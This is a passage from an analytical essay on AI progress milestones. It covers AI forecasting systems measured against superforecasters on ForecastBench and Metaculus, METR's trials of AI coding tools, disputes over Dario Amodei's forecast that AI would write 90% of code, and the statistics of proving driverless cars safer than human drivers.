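| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 | 22% |
| March 2026, using Brier scores | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 | 11% |
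| March 2026, using the Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 | 7% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the earlier half of each interval as half of a bell curve. It probably makes the projections look more certain than FRI intended. Kučinskas and colleagues warn that the intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the possibility that progress is nonlinear. The choice of scale alone moved the central date by two months, because a straight line in Brier scores becomes a curve in the Brier Index.

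The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared on July 16, 2026. All four intervals include that date, but the central estimates were four to ten months too late, and the most recent ones had the largest errors. The same two systems, from the AI company xAI and a start-up called Cassi, led the other models in both January and March. Those months without a new leader probably flattened the trend line and pushed the estimates later. The system that closed the gap, Cassi-2026-05-10, seems from its name to have entered on May 10. AI first passed the superforecasters on market questions on June 29, exactly when that system's 50-day wait would have ended. If it did enter on May 10, the ability had existed for seven weeks before the main leaderboard could show it.

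FRI's separate projections for the two kinds of question were much more accurate. In January, it projected that AI systems would reach parity on dataset questions in June, and they did so in May. It projected parity on market questions in August, and they reached it at the end of June. The projected overall date was later than either, probably because different systems led on each kind of question and the overall score requires one system to be good at both.

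Some of the surprise in July also came from a change of criterion. The projections were for when the best model's score would equal the superforecasters', but the announcement was that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That can be true of a system that is still somewhat behind.

Even so, the trend lines came closer than most people's forecasts. In a podcast shortly before the October projection, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey that FRI published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts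 by superforecasters, adds that many of those who gave early dates doubted that the result would mean much. One respondent expected some system to pass eventually by chance, given the number of evaluations.

### Rankings from partly scored tests

The first claims of parity were based on the preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecaster median on that leaderboard in March 2026. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one of the four was still above it. Good Judgment called the earlier result noise in a small sample.

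That was a fair description of the three entries that fell. Any group of systems that score just above a threshold on a few hundred questions will include some that were lucky, and their luck won't carry over to the next questions. The four entries also came from one company and probably answered the same questions, so they were weaker evidence than four separate successes. But these weaknesses didn't mean that parity on dataset questions was far off. Within weeks, by mid-July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

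In its paper on ranking methodology, FRI studied how quickly rankings settle. Dominus reports that the stability of rankings on market questions levels off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and that about 70% of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stay there, while the rest drop out. This is why FRI chose a 50-day wait. FRI considers its preliminary rankings robust. That is compatible with what happened in April, because the order of a long list can barely change even as the few systems closest to the human score move above or below it.

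Waiting for more questions to resolve reduces the effect of luck, but those with the nearest deadlines always resolve first. A round has only 250 dataset questions, so the 225 or more that have resolved ten days after a submission must nearly all be seven-day forecasts. When the system joins the main leaderboard at 50 days, its 30-day forecasts have resolved too, but its dataset forecasts for 90 days or more have not.

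Forecasts for later dates are harder. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes a test of AI models in a simulated world, where researchers can run the clock forward instead of waiting. The models' average error on numerical questions was nearly five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. Their Brier score on yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 to 0.264. The models made almost no mistakes about the current state of the simulated world, so misreading their reports does not fully explain the errors.

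Harder questions could change the ranking, because superforecasters may lose accuracy more slowly than other forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If superforecasters have a similar advantage over AI systems, early rankings understate it. Nobody can check this for the 2026 systems until their longer forecasts resolve, a delay that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) identifies as a general problem with live tests.

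Market questions can mislead in another way, because many of them are about whether something will happen by a deadline. The question about Mars, for example, can resolve before 2030 only if someone lands there. Suppose that 100 questions have deadlines a year away and that 20 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. One forecaster says 20% every time and is perfectly calibrated, while another always says 60%. After ten weeks about four questions have resolved, all of them Yes, and the calibrated forecaster looks worse, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.16. Once all 100 have resolved, the calibrated forecaster does better, with 0.16 against 0.32. FRI's original design limited this problem by scoring open market questions against the platform's latest probability, but this rewards forecasters for agreeing with the crowd.

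### Objections to the July finding

For each leading system, FRI calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all well above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Gaps of this size could plausibly arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters, but this doesn't show that the forecasters are equally accurate. With only 57 resolved market questions on the human side, a fairly large gap could go undetected. FRI noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also warned that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time.

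Good Judgment replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*, which objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company normally uses at least 16, who work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

Human skill is unlikely to change much in two years, so the baseline's age matters mainly because it lengthens the chain of statistical links. The working conditions matter more to what "parity" means, because AI has matched only the median forecast of superforecasters working separately. But the median of several people's forecasts is usually more accurate than any one person's, and a reader commenting on FRI's October 2025 post thought it unfair to compare that median with a single model. This objection is weaker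 for Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment also objects to the mix of questions. FRI accepts that dataset questions suit AI, because they reward looking up large amounts of data and working out base rates. It regards market questions as a better test of judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The templates for dataset questions have also been public since the superforecasters answered them, so developers can now build systems to suit them. These are good reasons not to generalise from ForecastBench to the political and strategic questions that Good Judgment's clients ask, but they don't show that superforecasters would have outperformed AI systems on the questions FRI used.

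### The value of a copied price

Good Judgment's remaining objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. FRI had found in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's answers to market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that 26 of 122 matched exactly. The company complained that nobody had examined whether the leading systems in July were doing the same. It also cited a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but its explanation for one forecast included heavy reliance on market-based trackers.

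Dominus measured how much seeing a market price improves a model's forecasts. FRI runs its own models on identical questions with and without the price in the prompt. They score 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, so on average these models make the forecast worse when they depart from the price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no better than a forecaster who copies the price.

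The superforecasters scored 75.6 on market questions and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so neither was merely copying the market price in the prompt. Both had that price as a starting point, however, so these questions measure how much a person or AI system can improve on it. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi told FRI that its system compares its own forecast with the market's and reconsiders if they differ significantly, a step that improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

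The small lead of Cassi's system over the superforecasters could come from using newer prices. Dominus found that prices from the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the older prices in the prompts. That difference of 0.0076 is larger than the system's lead of 0.0047 on adjusted scores. An AI system with web access could have looked up the newer prices. The superforecasters could have too, but they had up to ten days to answer and may often have answered early.

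### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus also asked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had really beaten the market. There were 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test. Even if none of them had any advantage over the market, about 13 would appear to beat it by chance in a test with a 2.5% false positive rate.

Dominus therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests. It ranks the p-values and sets a stricter threshold for a result when few others are as strong. With 527 tests, if only one entry stood out, it would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

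Cassi's system had the strongest result, with a p-value of 0.004, followed by the superforecasters with 0.017. Neither was significant after the correction, under which a p-value of 0.004 would have counted only if at least 43 entries had done as well. Dominus reached the same conclusion by setting aside the entries whose uncorrected results were clearly worse than the market's, which left 90. Two of those looked significantly better than the market, about as many as chance alone would produce if none had any advantage.

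Dominus still gives some weight to the uncorrected p-values for Cassi's system and the superforecasters, because FRI and Good Judgment had named them before the reanalysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, because they had been the human standard from the start and nobody chose them for their score. FRI singled out Cassi's system because it had come top, on results that were also in Dominus's data. The correction is meant to guard against picking the best of hundreds of entries and then testing it on the same results. The case that superforecasters beat the market is therefore somewhat stronger than the case that Cassi's system does, even though the estimated margin for Cassi's system is larger.

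The reanalysis also showed that published scores from different dates are hard to compare. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed, because the average difficulty in the adjustment formula had risen as other questions resolved. Over the same period, the best AI score rose only from 75.8 to 76.6, while the score a forecaster would have received for submitting the due-date market price fell from 76.3 to 72.3. The best AI score therefore went from half a point below the market to more than four points above it.

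A new round of superforecasts would remove the need for the long chain of comparisons and make the July finding much easier to check. FRI promised one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which Alexander wrote in November after talking to FRI staff, describes AI forecasters as equal to or better than top human forecasters on traditional questions and largely untested on long-range ones. The staff thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

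### Metaculus's contests with new human forecasts

Metaculus runs a separate test, now called FutureEval, that avoids two of the problems with ForecastBench. Metaculus collects new human forecasts each season and hides them from the AI systems, or bots, so the bots can't copy them. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, a group of experienced forecasters it selects, answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus then combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions, and compares the two teams.

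On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the Pro team gave to it. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these averages:

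| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given (p = 0.935) |

In mid-2025, these results gave no sign that the gap would almost close within a year. A straight line through the first four seasons shows the bots falling another 3.5 points behind each quarter. The intervals were wide enough to fit many other paths, and Metaculus said at the time that it saw no clear trend.

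On February 17, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its general community of forecasters by April and the Pros by mid-2027. The spring tournament, in which the bots nearly matched the Pros, had already been running for six weeks. The projection was more accurate than that result suggests, because it appears to have been based on models using one standard prompt, whereas the best bots in the tournament add their own research tools and combine several forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding of this kind is equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models, so parity in mid-2027 for plain models would correspond to about autumn 2026 for the best bots.

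The last spring questions resolved in May, but Wilson (2026) did not publish the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, until September 2. When Good Judgment argued in July that Metaculus's Pros had always led "by a large margin", it was relying on year-old results.

The 2026 results don't prove that the teams were equal in either season. In the summer, a p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 points implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could have had a modest lead. The margin of error is narrower for the spring, but Metaculus notes that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions and that the bots kept the average close by winning some of the others by more. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that spring. In the summer, Pros took the top four places, but bots took four of the top ten.

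In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, no better than the best bots did in 2024. The finding of near parity therefore applies to a small group of carefully built systems, and someone using an ordinary bot should not expect the same accuracy.

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, had come third in the spring contest behind two people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that the Cup has about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part in such contests. If fifty equally skilled forecasters competed and twenty of them were bots, a bot would win 40% of the time. The win is good evidence that the best bots are no longer far behind the best people, but weak evidence that they are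 ahead. In August, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, had similarly called the tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

Rankings in the Cup also depend on which competitors are included. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Claude model with Metaculus's standard prompt ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

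## First and later field results on AI coding tools

ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests test what AI systems can do by themselves. The longest record of how much they help people at ordinary work is in programming, where forecasters have followed two linked milestones: AI speeding up experienced programmers, and AI writing 90% of code. The best early evidence on the first came from a careful experiment, but its result probably stopped being true within a year. A chief executive forecast when the second would happen, and people still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

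### A slowdown in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized controlled trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon estimates, ran the trial between February and June 2025. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained about 1.1 million lines of code.

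Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks averaged two hours. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

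Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted output such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Those counts can rise when AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or when people split one job into several. METR fixed each task before the coin flip and measured the change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

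A negative result means AI saved time. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy.

| Source | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

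Every group got the direction of AI's effect wrong, and the developers still had it wrong after doing the work. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how AI changed those times. A programmer's report of being faster with AI is therefore weak evidence, because programmers who are slower may report the same thing.

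Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The AI was also unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings showed that when using AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing.

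Several of these causes are specific to the setting, and some were likely to weaken as models improved. Forecasters who read the full paper had reason to expect the headline result to change. Becker and colleagues cautioned that future models might speed up the same people on the same projects. They also had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core code for a task correctly, though it left out tests and documentation that the projects required.

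### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and by −4% for the new recruits, with an interval from −15% to +9%.

Both estimates are speedups, since a negative number means less time, but the signs are easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster.

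Both groups' intervals include zero effect, so neither result alone shows a speedup. The evidence of a change since the first experiment is stronger. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 0.82 times as long as tasks without it, down 31% from 1.19 times as long in the first trial. If the two estimates are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals, this change is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 2% of the time. The calculation is rough because it compares the original sixteen developers with the ten who agreed to return.

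METR called the new data only "very weak evidence" about the size of any improvement, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by declining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

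A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold tasks that AI helps with. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI then cuts the total from ten hours to eight, or 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI helps with, even a perfectly run trial on the remaining eight will show a saving of only one hour in eight, or 12.5%. If the developer withholds all four, the trial will show no effect.

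METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the real speedup. That follows if developers can tell which tasks AI will help with, as they can in the example. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's average effect by 43 percentage points, which gives some reason to doubt this. Developers' refusals to work without AI are also uncertain evidence of a speedup, because people who merely enjoy using it might refuse too. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor despite the slowdown. But by the second trial, developers had more experience with better tools, and some were turning down paid work to keep using them. The refusals are therefore moderate evidence of a speedup, but they help very little in estimating its size.

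### How a sound result loses its weight

The first trial was a good measurement of conditions at the time, but those conditions soon changed, partly because the tools improved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and that a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks. The two-hour tasks in METR's trial were therefore slightly too long for the typical model tested, but well within the range of its successors.

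Later users also practised far more. Only 44% of the developers in the first trial had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign of improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of practice, which seemed to count against inexperience as the explanation for the slowdown. But a usage study by Anthropic found that people using Claude Code, its coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate they pass 50 hours in less than three weeks, so the trial could not have detected skills that take months to develop.

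A small example shows how quickly this kind of change reduces a trial's weight. A forecaster starts with a 50% probability that the tools available at some later date will speed up experienced developers. Suppose a trial would find a slowdown 10% of the time if the tools it tested sped people up, and 80% of the time if they did not. A slowdown then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, and lowers the forecast for the tested tools from 50% to 11%.

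Suppose also that each time new tools replace the old ones, there is a 50% chance that the old result stops applying. If it stops applying, the forecaster must fall back on a general expectation about new tools. With s as the chance that the result still applies, the forecast is:

forecast = s × 11% + (1 − s) × general expectation

The table gives the forecast for a general expectation of 50%, as before, and for one of 80%, held by a forecaster who thinks AI companies are improving their tools.

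| Times new tools have replaced the old | Chance the result still applies | Forecast with an expectation of 50% | Forecast with an expectation of 80% | Effect of the trial on either forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 11% | −39 points |
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 46% | −19 points |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 63% | −10 points |
| 3 | 12.5% | 45% | 71% | −5 points |

A bigger trial would not have helped much, because even one that completely settled the question for the tools it tested would lower the last forecast by 6 points instead of 5. Once the tools have been replaced three times, the forecaster learns more from measuring how fast they are improving than from measuring the old ones more precisely.

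METR's results roughly fit this pattern. As a forecast for the returning developers, the first trial's +19% would have missed the later estimate by 37 percentage points. The developers' original forecast of −24%, which was badly wrong for the first trial, would have missed by 6. For the new recruits, the errors would have been 23 and 20 points, so the developers' forecast was hardly better.

The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured has held up better, since it depends more on people than on a particular model. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI had made them three times as fast and had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times. METR's trial, which was under way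 that month, found a slowdown, though it studied different people and used a different measure. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported lower gains than any other group.

### Amodei's 90% forecast

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the forecast about AI-written code on March 10, 2025, while answering a question about jobs. He thought it would take three to six months to reach a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

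The window for the first part therefore ran from June 10 to September 10, 2025. Amodei described the second part only as a possibility, so its failure to happen by March 2026 would be weak evidence against the forecast. He did not say whose code he meant or how to measure it. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that the forecast covered "all the code produced", a broader claim than his words required.

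On that broad reading, the forecast clearly failed. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. The chatbot's estimates are rough, but they would have to be very far off to change the verdict.

Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction. Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI* quotes him in October 2025 calling it "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

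*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed even the company-wide claim. It used public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI wrote around 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. If the count included all useful code, including single-use scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

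People who agreed on these estimates could still disagree about whether the forecast had come true. In a forum discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, one participant graded it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Another replied that lines are a poor measure of productivity but a natural measure of the amount of code. In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he had meant lines of code and that it had happened "at least at some places". He called this "a very weak criterion", much weaker than AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, which in turn was weaker than a 90% fall in the demand for engineers.

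The verdicts below combine these estimates with later figures from Anthropic and other companies.

| Reading of "90% of the code" | By September 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | No | Probably not |
| Code merged at Anthropic | No, about 50% | Yes, if "contributions" means merged code |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Possibly | Very probably |
| Code merged by some teams at Anthropic | Yes | Yes |

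Redwood Research took Amodei's range to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months. On the merged-code reading, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. If success at some teams is enough, it scores 0.12. AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists the prediction as missed. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the forecast, concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in putting it too simply, though its author had expected to laugh at the prediction.

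### More than 90% at one company

Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a prospectus filed in October for a public share sale, said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If the two figures measure the same thing and the May figure was below 90%, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, at or just beyond the end of Redwood Research's range and at least eight months after Amodei's deadline.

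That comparison is uncertain because Anthropic did not define "contribution". Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes contributions to the company's codebase, which suggests merged code, but the unit could be a line, an edit or a group of edits. If Claude makes nine changes of 20 lines each and a person makes one change of 200 lines, Claude has written 90% of the changes but 47% of the lines. Infobae also points out that Anthropic did not say how much of Claude's code goes into use without human editing.

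Counting only the code that people keep also lowers AI's share. Suppose AI writes 900 lines and a person writes 100. The person keeps all of their own lines and 44% of the AI's, the highest rate consistent with METR's 2025 trial. AI has then written 90% of the lines produced but 80% of those kept. The acceptance rate is surely higher with current models, which would bring the two figures closer together.

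Even so, a prospectus is better evidence than a remark on stage. A company selling a coding tool has a reason to publicise a high number, but misleading investors in a prospectus carries legal risks. Redwood Research had asked for such a figure in a formal document, although it also wanted an explanation of the method. It thought the lack of a clear retraction in 2025 was a worse sign than the missed forecast, partly because Anthropic had also predicted powerful AI by early 2027.

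Other companies report lower shares. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* lists about 75% at Google, more than 65% of new code at Snap, 60% at Airbnb, around 50% at Robinhood and 20% to 30% in some of Microsoft's projects. Some firms count new code, others count shipped code, and others include any AI-assisted work. Several shares are rising quickly. Google's was 25% in October 2024, and the financial company Chime reported a rise from 29% to 84% in four months.

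Individual programmers can be far ahead of any company's average. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced he had not written any code for more than two months. Much less is known about programmers in general. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of all changes saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but that figure excludes every other AI tool. Anthropic builds the tool its engineers use and describes itself as one of the heaviest users of its own technology, so its share of AI-written code is a poor estimate of the current average elsewhere.

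### From the share of code to the speed of work

The share of code written by AI is only loosely connected to how fast programmers work, which limits the value of Amodei's milestone as an early signal of the first one. Suppose a programmer spends half of each week writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that writing without using any of the programmer's time. The programmer saves 45% of the week and can do the original work about 1.8 times as fast. Any time spent checking the AI's code reduces the gain. The 1.8 figure is close to Redwood Research's guess in 2025 that 90% AI-written code would make engineers less than twice as productive.

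The amount of code that people produce may be more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, tried to work out the real gain using a standard economic formula:

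gain in total output = (gain in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa then adjusted for AI making code longer without making it do more. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they had access (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing 8 by 1.8 gives a real increase in code of about 4.4 times, which lowers the gain to 2.1. Kwa's overall estimate was about 2.5. The trial was not designed to measure code length, and the models used in it are now obsolete.

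In the October filing, Anthropic raised the figure from 8 to more than 45 times the 2024 average for July to September. The same formula gives a gain of 6.7 for 45, but there is much less reason to trust that result. Kwa's estimate holds up however easily code can substitute for a researcher's other work, but only because this assumption has two effects that happen to cancel when code output rises about 7.4 times. They don't cancel at 45 times. People may also be producing far more code of little value now that it takes almost no effort.

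Measurements from other companies suggest that extra review and defects offset some of the gain. *Vibe Coding* describes data that the software firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

Anthropic has also published a measure closer to what the share of code might seem to imply. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the company estimates Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 and worked with people on more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it. The following month, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions, by the company's count.

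## How many miles show that driverless cars are safer

The most important milestone for driverless cars is a fleet that kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A trial of coding tools can produce a result within months because a programmer finishes several tasks a week, but road deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for years before anyone can tell whether it has reached that milestone. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven in 2024, which is about one death every 83 million miles.

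### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. Its true death rate could still be high, because the fleet may have been lucky. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none is:

P(no deaths in n miles) = e^(−rn)

The upper bound on the rate is the value of r at which a deathless record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so:

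95% upper bound on the rate = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a fleet must drive at least 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.000000012) to show that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles.

The best-known estimate, 275 million miles, comes from Kalra and Paddock in *Driving to Safety*, which RAND published in 2016. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This lower rate accounts for the whole difference from 250 million. The safer human drivers become, the more miles a fleet needs to show that it is safer than they are. NHTSA's estimate of the human rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.06, which would raise the requirement to 283 million miles.

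These figures are minimums, because a fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Even with a death rate 80% below the human rate, a fleet would have only a 55% chance of no deaths over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles, so test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before companies sold them. The arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now much larger. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. Nearly all of the 271.3 million miles were driven in commercial service, so the public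 was exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated.

Waymo has driven roughly the distance RAND specified, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so a crash like this counts. With one death, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 and the required distance to about 395 million miles. With two deaths, the figures are 6.3 and about 525 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough to analyze deaths separately.

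### Commoner crashes as early signals

Less severe crashes happen more often, so it takes far fewer miles to show a difference in their rates. The first three rates below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the areas where it operates, and the last is the national death rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
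| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

Using a common outcome in place of a rare one, which medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, depends on a link between the two:

deaths per mile = injury crashes per mile × deaths per injury crash

A fleet with few injury crashes will also have few deaths unless its injury crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so its injury crashes would have to be about 5.6 times as likely to kill someone as those of human drivers for the death rates to be equal.

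The available evidence suggests that Waymo reduces deadly crashes by more than it reduces injury crashes overall. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer involving pedestrians, and both types are often deadlier than rear-end collisions. It has also reduced serious crashes by more than injury crashes in general.

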